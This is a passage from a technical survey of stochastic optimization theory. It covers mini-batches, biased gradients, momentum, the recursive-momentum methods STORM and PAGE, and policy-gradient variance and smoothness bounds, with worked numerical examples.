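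- Vidyasagar (2025), in *Convergence of Momentum-Based Optimization Algorithms with Time-Varying Parameters*, allows biased estimates and a variance that grows without limit over time. With suitable step sizes the gradient norm comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, but for general smooth functions this result does not specify how many steps it takes.

### Mini-batches

A mini-batch estimate averages b independent gradients at the same point, which reduces the variance from σ² to σ²/b. With K updates, the bound becomes

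2Δ/(ηK) + Lησ²/b.

Balancing the terms now gives √(8LΔσ²/(bK)), which is the same bound as before because bK is the total number of samples T. With a batch 20 times as large, the steps can be 20 times as long, and the method reaches the same bound in one twentieth as many updates. The table continues the example with Δ = L = σ = 1 and a target norm of 0.1.

| Batch size | Step size | Updates | Samples |
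|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 80,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 211 | 422,000 |

The trade between batch size and number of updates stops at a batch size of 2σ²/ε², here 200, because the step size has then reached 1/L. Larger batches still reduce the noise, but even exact gradients would need 200 updates, so most of the extra samples are wasted. Khaled and Richtárik find the same pattern under expected smoothness when sampling from a finite set. With suitable sampling probabilities, their bound on the total number of gradients is constant up to a batch size of order ε^{-2} and increases beyond it.

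Mini-batches are still useful on parallel hardware, where 400 updates of 200 samples each can take much less time than 80,000 sequential updates. They also help explain the exponent in ε^{-4}. Arjevani and colleagues observe that the number of samples needed to estimate one gradient, σ²/ε², is multiplied by the number of steps needed for exact descent, LΔ/ε².

### Biased estimates

Averaging removes only errors that cancel. Suppose that the expected estimate at x is ∇f(x) + b(x), where the bias b(x) has norm at most ζ everywhere. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, adapt the descent inequality to this case. With η ≤ 1/L, taking expectations in step 1 of the proof gives

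E f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − η⟨∇f(x_t), ∇f(x_t) + b(x_t)⟩ + (η/2)‖∇f(x_t) + b(x_t)‖² + Lη²σ²/2.

Expanding the inner product and the square cancels the cross terms between ∇f and b. What remains is −(η/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖² + (η/2)‖b(x_t)‖² + Lη²σ²/2, and summing as before yields

(1/T) Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ² + ζ².

More steps, smaller steps or larger batches do not reduce the last term, and it is not an artefact of the proof. For f(x) = x²/2 and an oracle that always returns x + 0.1, gradient descent settles at x = −0.1, where the true gradient has norm 0.1 = ζ. If the bias is below the target, gradient descent can still reach the target but needs more samples. In the running example, a bias of 0.06 takes up 0.0036 of the permitted squared norm of 0.01. The other two terms must fit into the remaining 0.0064, which takes about 195,000 samples instead of 80,000.

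The objective can also grow while the gradient norm stays bounded. Ajalloeian and Stich consider a convex function f that equals |x| outside the interval from −1 to 1, and an oracle that subtracts 2 from every gradient. To the right of 1, the true gradient is 1 and the oracle returns −1, so descent moves right forever and f increases without limit. The bound still holds because the gradient norm is 1 and ζ is 2.

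Bias in proportion to the gradient is less harmful. If ‖b(x)‖² ≤ m‖∇f(x)‖² for some m < 1, there is no floor, but the number of steps increases by a factor of 1/(1−m) without noise and 1/(1−m)² when noise dominates. Top-k compression, which reduces communication between machines by sending only the k largest of the d gradient coordinates, satisfies this condition with m = (d−k)/d. Keeping 1% of the coordinates can therefore require up to 100 times as many steps without noise. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) proves convergence under a more general condition that combines bias with expected smoothness. It bounds the smallest expected squared gradient norm in the run instead of the average.

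Sometimes the user can control the floor. If only function values are available, one can draw a random Gaussian direction u and estimate the gradient by (f(x + μu) − f(x))·u/μ, where μ > 0 sets the distance between the two evaluations. Ghadimi and Lan use Nesterov's result that the bias of this estimate is at most (μ/2)L(d+3)^{3/2}. For L = 1 and d = 97 this bound is 500μ, so μ = 0.00002 keeps the bias to at most 0.01. With μ small enough, the method needs O(dε^{-4}) evaluations in the norm convention.

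More data can also reduce bias in reinforcement learning. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, study an objective that distorts probabilities the way people tend to. They prove that their gradient estimator is consistent, meaning that its error vanishes as the number of trajectories grows. The estimator may still be biased for a finite batch, but larger batches reduce the bias as well as the variance.

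### Momentum

Momentum replaces the latest gradient estimate with a running average:

m_t = βm_{t−1} + (1−β)g_t,  x_{t+1} = x_t − ηm_t,

where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, a sampled gradient g moves the parameters by 0.1ηg immediately, 0.09ηg in the next step, 0.081ηg after that, and ηg in total. Each sample has the same total effect as in stochastic gradient descent, but spread over several steps.

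A change of variables makes this precise. Let z_t = x_t − (ηβ/(1−β))m_{t−1}. Substituting the two update rules gives

z_{t+1} = z_t − ηg_t,

so z_t takes ordinary stochastic gradient steps, except that the gradients come from x_t. Applying the descent inequality to z_t produces the same noise term, Lη²σ²/2, as before. The distance between z_t and x_t is proportional to η, and for a fixed β it adds only terms of order η³. The balanced step size therefore scales as before, and the gradient norm still falls like T^{-1/4}. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* reports the same complexity guarantee for both methods under bounded variance, although momentum often works much better in practice, especially in computer vision. One analysis it cites proves an advantage early in the run.

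A longer average reduces the noise further, but it does not necessarily give a better rate, because it relies more on gradients taken at old points. This is easiest to analyse for normalised momentum, which uses steps of fixed length, x_{t+1} = x_t − ηm_t/‖m_t‖. Normalisation can fail without momentum. *Momentum Improves Normalized SGD* (Cutkosky and Mehta, 2020) illustrates this with a stationary point where the gradient estimate is usually small and positive but occasionally large and negative. For example, if the estimate is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and −0.9 with probability 0.1, its mean is zero, but after normalisation the values are 1 and −1, with mean 0.8, so the algorithm drifts away. Earlier analyses avoided this by using batch sizes of order T, and the paper proves that momentum makes such large batches unnecessary.

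Jiang and colleagues give a short proof. By the descent inequality, a normalised step lowers f by at least η‖∇f(x_t)‖ − 2η‖e_t‖ − Lη²/2, where e_t = m_t − ∇f(x_t) is the error of the average. Let α = 1 − β, so that the average covers roughly the last 1/α gradients. Apart from a starting error that dies out, the expected size of e_t is at most σ√α + Lη/α. The first part is the noise left after averaging. The second is the drift of the true gradient while the algorithm moved a distance of about η/α. Summing over the run bounds the average gradient norm, up to smaller terms, by

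Δ/(ηT) + 2σ√α + 2Lη/α.

The choices α = T^{-1/2} and η = T^{-3/4} make all three terms proportional to T^{-1/4}. For T = 10,000 and Δ = L = σ = 1, the terms are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. A longer average reduces noise but increases drift. Shorter steps reduce that drift but slow progress. No other choice of η and α improves the rate, because the product of the first term, the square of the second and the third is always 8LΔσ²/T. The largest term is therefore at least (8LΔσ²/T)^{1/4}, which equals the bound for stochastic gradient descent.

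The constants differ much more than the rates. In the running example, Jiang and colleagues' bound for this method guarantees a gradient norm of 0.1 after about 32 million samples, and Cutkosky and Mehta's after about 2 billion, compared with 80,000 for stochastic gradient descent. These are upper bounds from proofs that do not optimise constants, so they are a poor guide to which method is faster in practice. Jiang and colleagues' version also does not need Δ, L or σ to set its parameters.

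Normalisation also limits the damage from very large errors, because no single sample can lengthen a step. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) analyses the same algorithm assuming only that the pth moment of the sampled gradients is bounded, which allows infinite variance when p is below 2.

Improving the rate requires reducing the drift. Cutkosky and Mehta evaluate each new gradient at a point extrapolated beyond the current one. If the Hessian also changes at a limited rate, this cancels most of the drift and gives a gradient-norm rate of T^{-2/7}. Recursive momentum instead estimates the drift from gradients of the same sample at two successive points, and reaches T^{-1/3} under mean-squared smoothness.

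## How recursive momentum gives the rate (1/T)^{2/3}

Smoothness and bounded variance are not enough to reduce the squared gradient norm at the rate T^{-2/3}. A lower bound by Arjevani and colleagues rules this out, even for algorithms that evaluate each sample at several points. The faster methods need both an oracle that evaluates the same sample at two points and a condition that keeps the two gradient estimates close when the points are close.

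### Mean-squared smoothness

A gradient oracle is mean-squared smooth if, for some constant L̄,

E‖g(x, z) − g(y, z)‖² ≤ L̄²‖x − y‖² for all x and y.

Both gradients use the same z. In the earlier example, f is the average of (x − 1)²/2 and (x + 1)²/2. If the draw selects the first piece, the oracle returns x − 1 and y − 1, which differ by x − y. The second piece gives the same difference, so L̄ = 1 and the noise cancels. With a separate draw for each point, the two errors would differ by 2 half the time, and the mean squared difference between the gradients would be at least 2, however close x and y are.

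Sharing the sample does not guarantee this cancellation. Suppose f(x) = x²/2 and z is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The oracle returns x + z if ⌊1000x⌋ is even and x − z if it is odd. Its answers are unbiased and have variance 1 everywhere, but at two points 0.001 apart the same z produces opposite errors, and the mean squared difference between the answers is about 4. The difference stays near 4 even for points arbitrarily close together on either side of a switch, so no finite L̄ can bound it in terms of their distance.

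By Jensen's inequality, a mean-squared smooth oracle implies that f itself is L̄-smooth, so the smallest valid L is at most L̄, and it can be much smaller. For example, if f is the average of 50x² and −49x², then f(x) = x²/2 and L = 1, but the sampled gradients are 100x and −98x, so L̄ is about 99.

The ratio L̄/L affects when the faster methods are worth using. Up to constants, Arjevani and colleagues give ΔL̄σε^{-3} as the leading term in the number of stochastic gradients these methods need, compared with ΔLσ²ε^{-4} for stochastic gradient descent. The first is smaller only if ε, the target gradient norm, is below σL/L̄. If σ = 1 and L̄ = 99L, ε must be below about 0.01.

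### The STORM update

STORM, short for stochastic recursive momentum, is the simplest of these methods to write down. Cutkosky and Orabona (2020), in *Momentum-Based Variance Reduction in Non-Convex SGD*, define it by

d_t = (1 − a)[d_{t−1} + g(x_t, z_t) − g(x_{t−1}, z_t)] + a·g(x_t, z_t),  x_{t+1} = x_t − ηd_t,

where the momentum weight a is between 0 and 1. The stored vector d_{t−1} estimates the gradient at the previous point x_{t−1}. The difference g(x_t, z_t) − g(x_{t−1}, z_t) estimates how much the gradient has changed since then, so the square bracket is an updated estimate for x_t. The last term mixes in a little of the new sample's gradient, which gradually replaces old errors with fresh, independent ones.

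The method reduces to stochastic gradient descent when a = 1, and to ordinary momentum with β = 1 − a when the difference term is removed. When a = 0, past errors never decay, so the errors of all the differences accumulate.

Each update computes two gradients on the current sample, one at x_t and one at x_{t−1}. The gradient at x_{t−1} cannot be reused from the previous step, because that step used a different sample.

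### How the error evolves

Let e_t = d_t − ∇f(x_t) be the error of the estimate, and let n_t(x) = g(x, z_t) − ∇f(x) be the noise of sample z_t at the point x. Subtracting ∇f(x_t) from the update gives

e_t = (1 − a)e_{t−1} + a·n_t(x_t) + (1 − a)[n_t(x_t) − n_t(x_{t−1})].

The sample z_t is new, so the last two terms have mean zero given everything that happened before. Their products with e_{t−1} therefore vanish on average when we square both sides. The inequality ‖u + v‖² ≤ 2‖u‖² + 2‖v‖² separates the two noise terms. Bounded variance controls the first and mean-squared smoothness the second:

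E‖e_t‖² ≤ (1 − a)²E‖e_{t−1}‖² + 2a²σ² + 2L̄²E‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖².

If every step has length s and a is small, the squared error settles at no more than about aσ² + L̄²s²/a. The first term is the noise left after averaging over roughly 1/a samples, and the second is due to drift. Ordinary momentum has a similar noise term, but its drift term is L²s²/a².

In ordinary momentum, the changes in the true gradient can all point the same way, so their lengths add up. STORM corrects for these changes on average, leaving only the random errors of the corrections. These errors have mean zero given the past, so their expected squared lengths add up instead. With a = 0.01 and L̄ = L, this makes the drift term 100 times smaller.

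### The potential function

The descent inequality for a step along an inexact gradient is

f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − (η/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖² − (η/2)(1 − L̄η)‖d_t‖² + (η/2)‖e_t‖².

A step with a large error e_t can therefore increase f. The proof deals with this by following a potential function, the sum of the objective and a multiple of the squared error:

Φ_t = f(x_t) + (η/(2a))‖e_t‖².

Li (2021), in *A Short Note of PAGE*, uses a potential of this form for a related method, and it gives a short proof for STORM with constant η and a. One update changes the potential in four ways:

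1. The gradient term lowers it by (η/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖².
2. The old error raises f by at most (η/2)‖e_t‖². But the squared error also shrinks by at least a fraction a, which lowers the second part of Φ by (η/(2a))·a‖e_t‖². This is the same amount, so the two cancel.
3. The movement of the iterate adds at most (L̄²η³/a)‖d_t‖² to the second part of Φ. With a = 4L̄²η² this is (η/4)‖d_t‖², and the negative ‖d_t‖² term in the descent inequality covers it if η is at most 1/(2L̄).
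4. The fresh noise adds (η/(2a))·2a²σ² = ηaσ².

In expectation, Φ therefore changes by at most −(η/2)E‖∇f(x_t)‖² + ηaσ² per step. Suppose that the first estimate d_0 is the average of B gradients at x_0, so that its mean squared error is at most σ²/B. Adding up T steps and multiplying by 2/(ηT) gives

(1/T) Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + 2aσ² + σ²/(aBT).

If η is of order T^{-1/3}, then a = 4L̄²η² is of order T^{-2/3}. The first term is of order 1/(T^{-1/3}·T) = T^{-2/3}, and the second is of order T^{-2/3} because a is. The third is of order T^{-1/3}/B, so it matches the other two if B is of order T^{1/3}.

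The best step size for the first two terms is η = ½(Δ/(L̄²σ²T))^{1/3}, which makes their sum 6(L̄Δσ/T)^{2/3}. Setting this sum equal to ε² gives a number of updates proportional to L̄Δσ/ε³.

In the running example, Δ = L = L̄ = σ = 1 and the target norm is 0.1. With B = T^{1/3}, the whole bound is 7T^{-2/3}, which falls to 0.01 after about 18,500 updates. The step size is 0.019 and a is 1/700. Each update uses two gradients, so the total is about 37,000, compared with 80,000 for stochastic gradient descent with step size 0.005.

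A sharper analysis reduced the 80,000 to about 20,000. Keeping the exact factors (1 − a)² in the STORM proof reduces the 37,000 to under 14,000, so STORM's advantage at this accuracy is small under both the simple and the sharper bounds. For a target of 0.01, the simple bounds rise from 37,000 to 37 million gradients and from 80,000 to 800 million.

### The initial batch and how to avoid it

The proof needs the initial batch, even though it contains only 27 gradients in the example. With a single gradient at the start, the third term alone would be 700/18,500, or about 0.038, almost four times the permitted squared norm. Changing a does not solve the problem, because when B = 1 the last two terms of the bound are 2aσ² and σ²/(aT). Their product is 2σ⁴/T, so at least one is of order T^{-1/2} or larger, as in stochastic gradient descent.

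The first estimate's error lasts too long when a is constant and small. With a = 1/700, about 99% of it remains after ten updates. With a_t = t^{-2/3}, which starts at 1 and decreases, less than 2% remains in the tenth estimate.

Cutkosky and Orabona use this effect to avoid the batch. They let η_t decrease like t^{-1/3} and a_t like t^{-2/3}. The weight on the squared error in their potential is proportional to 1/η_{t−1}, so it is moderate at the start, when the error is large, and grows as the steps shrink. With constant parameters, that weight is of order T^{1/3} from the start. The noise terms η_t·a_t in their method are of order 1/t and add up to about ln T, so the bound on the average squared gradient norm gains a logarithmic factor and is of order T^{-2/3} ln T.

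Steps of fixed length, as in normalised momentum, avoid both the batch and the logarithm. Jiang and colleagues take such steps along d_t, with η = a = T^{-2/3}. A starting error of size σ lasts for about 1/a = T^{2/3} updates, a fraction T^{-1/3} of the run, so it adds about σT^{-1/3} to the average error norm, which matches the target rate for the norm. In an average of squares it would add σ²T^{-1/3}, which is far above the target of T^{-2/3}. The proof for fixed-length steps uses norms throughout, so this larger term does not arise.

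### From SVRG to PAGE

STORM came after several methods that also compare gradients of the same sample at two points but regularly stop to compute a very accurate gradient. The first widely used one was SVRG, stochastic variance-reduced gradient, which Johnson and Zhang proposed in 2013 for averages of n functions. It stores a snapshot x̃ and the full gradient there, and estimates the gradient at x_t by

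∇f(x̃) + g(x_t, z) − g(x̃, z).

In 2016 two groups proved that a version of SVRG finds an ε-FOSP of a non-convex average of n functions with O(n + n^{2/3}ε^{-2}) gradients. Gradient descent needs O(nε^{-2}), because each step computes all n gradients. In 2017, SCSG replaced the full gradient with an average over a batch of about b = σ²/ε² samples, so it also works on an unlimited stream of data. It needs on the order of b + b^{2/3}ε^{-2} gradients, or ε^{-10/3}, so the squared gradient norm falls like T^{-3/5} after T gradients.

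The remaining inefficiency comes from comparing each point with the snapshot x̃. After m steps of length s, the current point can be ms away from x̃, and the squared error of the estimate can reach L̄²m²s². *SPIDER* (2018) introduced a way to track a changing quantity by starting from an accurate estimate and adding unbiased estimates of each successive change. Applied to gradients, it compares x_t with x_{t−1} instead of x̃. The squared errors of the m differences then add up to at most L̄²ms². This reduces the number of gradient evaluations to b + √b·ε^{-2}, which is of order ε^{-3}, so the squared gradient norm falls like T^{-2/3}. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, b is 10,000, and the factor multiplying ε^{-2} falls from about 464 to 100.

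SPIDER never forgets errors between restarts, so it needs a new large batch at fixed intervals. Li, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *PAGE*, replace the fixed intervals with a random choice at each step:

- With probability p, d_t is the average of b fresh gradients at x_t.
- Otherwise, d_t = d_{t−1} plus the average of g(x_t, z) − g(x_{t−1}, z) over b′ fresh samples, where b′ is much smaller than b.

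The error recursion resembles that of STORM:

E‖e_t‖² ≤ (1 − p)E‖e_{t−1}‖² + (1 − p)(L̄²/b′)E‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖² + pσ²/b.

STORM removes a little of the old error at every step, whereas PAGE occasionally removes all of it. Li's potential is f(x_t) + (η/(2p))‖e_t‖², and the argument is the same as before. It allows a step size of 1/(L̄(1 + √((1 − p)/(pb′)))) and gives

(1/T) Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} E‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + σ²/(pbT) + σ²/b.

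The last term does not shrink with T, so the batch size b must depend on the target ε. Setting b = 2σ²/ε² makes this term half of the permitted ε². The recommended probability, p = b′/(b + b′), makes the expected number of samples used for fresh batches equal to the number used for differences.

In the running example, b is 200. With b′ = 1, PAGE draws a fresh batch about once in 201 steps and needs about 6,260 updates and 19,000 gradients. Raising b′ to 14 increases the step size from 0.066 to about 0.5. PAGE then needs 820 updates but 32,000 gradients, and can be faster on parallel hardware. These figures include both gradients in each difference, whereas in Li's formula each pair counts as one.

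The table gives the number of gradients that the simple bounds require for Δ = L = L̄ = σ = 1.

| Target norm | Stochastic gradient descent | STORM with initial batch | PAGE with b′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80,000 | 37,000 | 19,000 |
| 0.01 | 800 million | 37 million | 17 million |
| 0.001 | 8 trillion | 37 billion | 17 billion |

PAGE also applies to a fixed set of n training examples. The fresh batch is then the full set, so its gradient is exact and the bound needs no assumption on the variance. With n = 1,000,000, b′ = 1,000, Δ = L = L̄ = 1 and a target of 0.01, the bound is about 120 million gradients. Gradient descent needs 20,000 passes over the data, or 20 billion gradients.

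### Methods that set their own parameters

The step sizes above depend on L̄, Δ and σ. The main version of STORM replaces part of this knowledge with observed gradients:

η_t = k/(w + Σ_{i≤t}‖g_i‖²)^{1/3},  a_{t+1} = cη_t²,

where g_i is the sampled gradient at x_i. Noise keeps the sampled gradients from vanishing, so the sum grows roughly in proportion to t and η_t falls like t^{-1/3}. Without noise, the gradients shrink as the method converges and the steps stay longer. The gradient norm falls like T^{-1/2} up to logarithms in that case, and the leading noise term is σ^{1/3}T^{-1/3}. The user does not need to know σ, but the constants k, w and c still depend on the smoothness constant and on a bound G for the norm of every sampled gradient.

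*STORM+* (Levy, Kavis and Cevher, 2021) removes the remaining constants. The momentum weight is a_{t+1} = (1 + Σ_{i≤t}‖g_i‖²)^{-2/3}, and the step size is (Σ_{i≤t}‖d_i‖²/a_{i+1})^{-1/3}. The method keeps the T^{-1/3} rate for the gradient norm, but the proof assumes that both the sampled gradients and the range of f are bounded. The expected return of a policy with bounded rewards has a bounded range, but even f(x) = x² violates both assumptions.

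The guarantee also depends on the unknown constants. The coefficient of its T^{-1/2} term contains (LG⁴)^{3/2}, which equals one million when L = 1 and G = 10.

Later methods weaken these assumptions. According to Jiang and colleagues, META-STORM does not need a bounded objective, and Ada-STORM needs neither bounded gradients nor a bounded objective. But Ada-STORM requires the length of the run to be known in advance and starts with a batch of order T^{1/3}.

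### One output for three conditions

All of these guarantees assume that the user knows which condition holds. If mean-squared smoothness fails, the proof for STORM gives no guarantee, and the user might have done better with stochastic gradient descent. The three-stage algorithm that Jiang and colleagues published in October 2026 does not require the user to choose between methods or supply any constants.

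For a budget of T gradients, the algorithm sets n to T/7, rounded down, and runs three stages of n fixed-length steps:

1. Normalised momentum, with steps of length n^{-3/4}.
2. STORM, with steps of length n^{-2/3} and a = n^{-2/3}.
3. Steps of length n^{-1/2} along the latest sampled gradient.

Each stage starts where the previous one ended and stores one of its own iterates, chosen uniformly at random. The algorithm then selects one of the three stored points as described earlier, using n fresh gradients at each. The second stage takes one gradient at its first step and two at each later step, so the total is n + (2n − 1) + n + 3n = 7n − 1.

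A bad stage could leave the next one starting at a point where f is very high. To control this, the descent argument for a stage bounds the expected value of f at its endpoint as well as the gradient norm at its stored point. When the second stage starts, the expected gap between f and its lowest value is at most Δ + 4σ + 2.5L, which does not grow with T.

If gradients are exact, the STORM estimate is exact too, and the second stage adds at most L/2 to the gap before the third begins. If gradients are noisy, the iterates can wander in the third stage, but the points stored earlier remain available.

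The table compares the guarantees with the earlier bounds for methods that are given the condition and the constants. The target norm is 0.1 and every constant is one.

| Condition | Bound on the expected norm | Gradients needed | Method tuned to the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth objective, bounded variance | 11n^{-1/4} | 1.02 billion | 80,000 (stochastic gradient descent) |
| Mean-squared smoothness as well | 19n^{-1/3} | 48 million | 37,000 (STORM) |
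| Exact gradients | 5n^{-1/2} | 17,500 | 200 (gradient descent) |

The rates match, but at this accuracy the proven guarantee is worse by a factor of between about 90 and 13,000 when the constants are unknown. Some of that gap comes from slack in the proofs, and a user who guesses the constants badly also loses efficiency.

If the budget is unknown, the algorithm can restart with a doubled budget and keep the last completed output. Jiang and colleagues also give a version that never returns to the starting point. It runs three optimisation paths in parallel and periodically selects among points stored along them. The momentum and STORM paths work in blocks. If at least half of the gradient estimates in a block are large compared with the current accuracy, the next block is shorter; otherwise it is longer, so that the path averages more samples.

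This version attains the same three rates at every budget. However, for noisy gradients its simplified bounds grow as the 5/2 power of a sum of Δ and the squares of the other constants, with a numerical factor of up to 10⁹ that the paper describes as deliberately loose. Two paths are enough if an extra factor of √(log T) is acceptable in the first condition. The paper contains no experiments, so the algorithm's practical performance is an open question.

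### Gains in practice

The better exponent has had less effect on neural network training than one might expect from the table of sample counts. In *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning*, Defazio and Bottou (2018) measured how much variance reduction occurs in convolutional networks for image classification. Cutkosky and Orabona cite that study for SVRG's limited success in practice, and suggest that SVRG's large batches and sensitivity to step size may be partly responsible.

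Tondji, Kashubin and Cisse (2021), in *Variance Reduction in Deep Learning*, point to data augmentation, which alters each training image at random, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. If the two gradients in a difference use different random choices, they no longer come from the same sample, and their noise does not cancel.

In a modest test of STORM, Cutkosky and Orabona trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and tuned one parameter for each method. STORM reduced the training loss somewhat faster per iteration than AdaGrad and Adam, another widely used adaptive method, but its test accuracy was only marginally better than AdaGrad's. Each STORM iteration computes two gradients, so a small lead per iteration can disappear when the methods are compared by total computation. Li and colleagues report a clearer result for PAGE, which trained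 several image networks much faster than stochastic gradient descent and reached higher test accuracy.

Recent work combines recursive momentum with the optimisers used for language models. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, acknowledge that variance reduction had not been widely successful in training large models. They scale STORM's correction and add it to optimisers such as AdamW, a variant of Adam that is standard for language models. In their tests on GPT-2 models, the result consistently beat AdamW by a large margin. *MARS-M* (2025) adds the same kind of correction to Moonlight, a version of the matrix-based optimiser Muon. It reports consistent improvements in loss and on downstream tasks, but describes them more modestly.

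The developers of the methods reported all of these positive results, and they measured loss or accuracy instead of the gradient norm that the theorems bound. Paczolay and colleagues describe the empirical improvements of variance-reduced policy gradient methods over the basic algorithm as modest.

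## When the expected return is smooth and its gradient estimate has bounded variance

The rates for stochastic gradient descent require a smooth objective and unbiased gradient estimates with bounded variance. The expected return of a policy meets both requirements if the rewards are bounded and the policy's score, the gradient of log π_θ(a | s) with respect to θ, is bounded and Lipschitz continuous in θ. The smoothness constant and the variance bound grow quickly as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

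### Estimating the gradient from trajectories

Suppose, as before, that each episode ends after every step with probability 1 − γ. Let p(τ | θ) be the probability of trajectory τ and R(τ) its undiscounted total reward. Then J(θ) is the sum of p(τ | θ)R(τ) over all trajectories, and only p depends on θ. By the chain rule ∇p = p·∇log p, so

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ R(τ)∇p(τ | θ) = E[R(τ)∇log p(τ | θ)].

This log-derivative identity turns the gradient into an average over trajectories, which the agent can estimate by running the policy. It also removes the environment from the calculation. The logarithm turns the product of probabilities in p into a sum, and the terms for transitions and stopping do not depend on θ. What remains is the sum of the scores. REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992, therefore uses the estimate

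g(θ, τ) = R(τ)·(ψ_0 + ψ_1 + … + ψ_{H−1}),

where ψ_h is the score of the action at step h and H is the length of the trajectory.

For the earlier one-decision problem with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the softmax score of an action is the vector with 1 in that action's coordinate and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of action probabilities. Multiplying each action's score by its reward gives the three possible gradient estimates, which at θ = (0, 0, 0) are (0.667, −0.333, −0.333), (−0.3, 0.6, −0.3) and (−0.033, −0.033, 0.067). A step along any of these raises the probability of the chosen action, and a larger reward raises it more. Their average, (0.111, 0.078, −0.189), is the exact gradient, and a step along it lowers only the third parameter.

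REINFORCE multiplies every reward by every score, including the scores of actions that came later and could not have affected it. These products only add noise, because the expected score in any state is zero: Σ_a π_θ(a | s)∇log π_θ(a | s) is the gradient of Σ_a π_θ(a | s), which is always 1. The GPOMDP estimator, due to Baxter and Bartlett, leaves them out:

g(θ, τ) = Σ_{h=0}^{H−1} (ψ_0 + … + ψ_h)·r_h,

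where r_h is the reward for the action at step h.

For example, suppose that every reward is 1 whatever the agent does and that each score is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The true gradient is then zero. In an episode of 100 steps, the REINFORCE estimate has a mean square of 100²·100 = 1,000,000. GPOMDP reduces this to 1² + 2² + … + 100² = 338,350. Both mean squares grow as the cube of the episode length.

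### Variance

The first condition on the policy bounds the mean squared norm of the score by c² in every state. Scores at different steps are uncorrelated, because each has mean zero given everything that happened before. The mean squared norm of ψ_0 + … + ψ_h is therefore at most (h + 1)c², whereas it could reach (h + 1)²c² if the scores all pointed the same way.

Two papers use this fact to bound the variance of GPOMDP with random stopping, and arrive at different numerical factors. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, the bound is 8c²R_max²/(1−γ)³ in Paczolay and colleagues and 4c²R_max²/(1−γ)³ in Cesani and colleagues. Both are correct upper bounds for the same estimator, and they differ only in the order of the steps:

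- Paczolay and colleagues bound the typical size of each reward's contribution by cR_max·γ^{h/2}√(h+1) and add these sizes up. The result is c²R_max²/(1−√γ)³. Since 1 − √γ is at least (1 − γ)/2, this is at most the bound with factor 8.
- Cesani and colleagues first fix the episode length H. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the mean squared estimate by c²R_max²·H²(H + 1)/2. Averaging over H gives at most 3/(1−γ)³ + 1/(1−γ)², times c²R_max², which is at most the bound with factor 4.

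The second paper requires γ to be close enough to 1, but the last inequality holds for every γ. It also assumes a uniform bound on the scores, but the proof uses only their mean square, so the factor 4 is valid under the weaker condition too. In the example with constant rewards, the exact variance for γ = 0.99 is 1.99 million, against bounds of 4 and 8 million, so no proof can improve the order (1−γ)^{-3} for this estimator.

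### Smoothness

The policy gradient is a sum over steps, ∇J(θ) = Σ_h γ^h E[r_h(ψ_0 + … + ψ_h)]. A small change in θ affects the term for step h by changing the scores ψ_0, …, ψ_h, as it would in any optimisation problem, and by changing the distribution of trajectories over which the expectation is taken.

The second condition on the policy controls the first effect. It requires that moving the parameters by a distance D changes the score by at most L_S·D in root mean square. The h + 1 scores then change the term by at most R_max(h+1)L_S·D. For the second effect, another use of the log-derivative identity produces the product of the summed scores with themselves, and the bound on their mean square limits the change to R_max(h+1)c²·D. Adding up the steps with weights γ^h, and using Σ_h γ^h(h+1) = 1/(1−γ)², gives

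L ≤ R_max(c² + L_S)/(1−γ)².

Paczolay and colleagues assume that the return is smooth, while Cesani and colleagues prove this bound. Here too the proof requires only the mean square of the scores. If the scores at different steps were correlated, the second effect could grow like (h + 1)², and L would be of order (1−γ)^{-3}.

### How many trajectories are enough

Gradient ascent with REINFORCE or GPOMDP estimates is often called vanilla policy gradient. Its ε^{-4} complexity follows from Ghadimi and Lan's theory of stochastic gradient descent, as Huang, Gao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods*, and not from Williams's paper. Paczolay and colleagues substitute the constants above into that theory. The initial gap Δ is at most 2R_max/(1−γ), L is of order (1−γ)^{-2} and σ² is of order (1−γ)^{-3}, so the product LΔσ² leads to O((1−γ)^{-6}ε^{-4}) trajectories.

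For a softmax policy with one parameter per state and action, the mean squared score is at most 1 and L_S is 1/2, regardless of the number of states and actions. The table shows the earlier bound of 8LΔσ²/ε⁴ for these values and R_max = 1, using the factor 4 for the variance and a target gradient norm of 0.1.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Average episode length | 10 | 100 |
| Bound on Δ | 20 | 200 |
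| Bound on L | 150 | 15,000 |
| Bound on σ² | 4,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Step size | 8 × 10^{-9} | 8 × 10^{-14} |
| Trajectories | 9.6 × 10^{11} | 9.6 × 10^{17} |
| Environment steps | 9.6 × 10^{12} | 9.6 × 10^{19} |

Making episodes ten times longer multiplies the bound on the number of trajectories by a million and the bound on environment steps by ten million. These step sizes are impractical for training. Because the bound covers the worst case in every constant at once, it shows how the amount of data required can grow rather than how much a typical problem needs.

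Much of the factor of a million also comes from the choice of units, because returns can be ten times larger at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.9 while the target stays at 0.1. Multiplying the rewards by 1 − γ, as in the earlier example, reduces the bound on Δ to 2 and makes L and σ² both of order 1/(1−γ). The bound on the number of trajectories becomes 96(1−γ)^{-2}ε^{-4}. For a target of 0.1 on the new scale, this is 9.6 × 10^7 for γ = 0.9 and 9.6 × 10^9 for γ = 0.99, a ratio of 100. Four of the six powers of 1/(1−γ) therefore disappear when the accuracy is relative to the range of returns.

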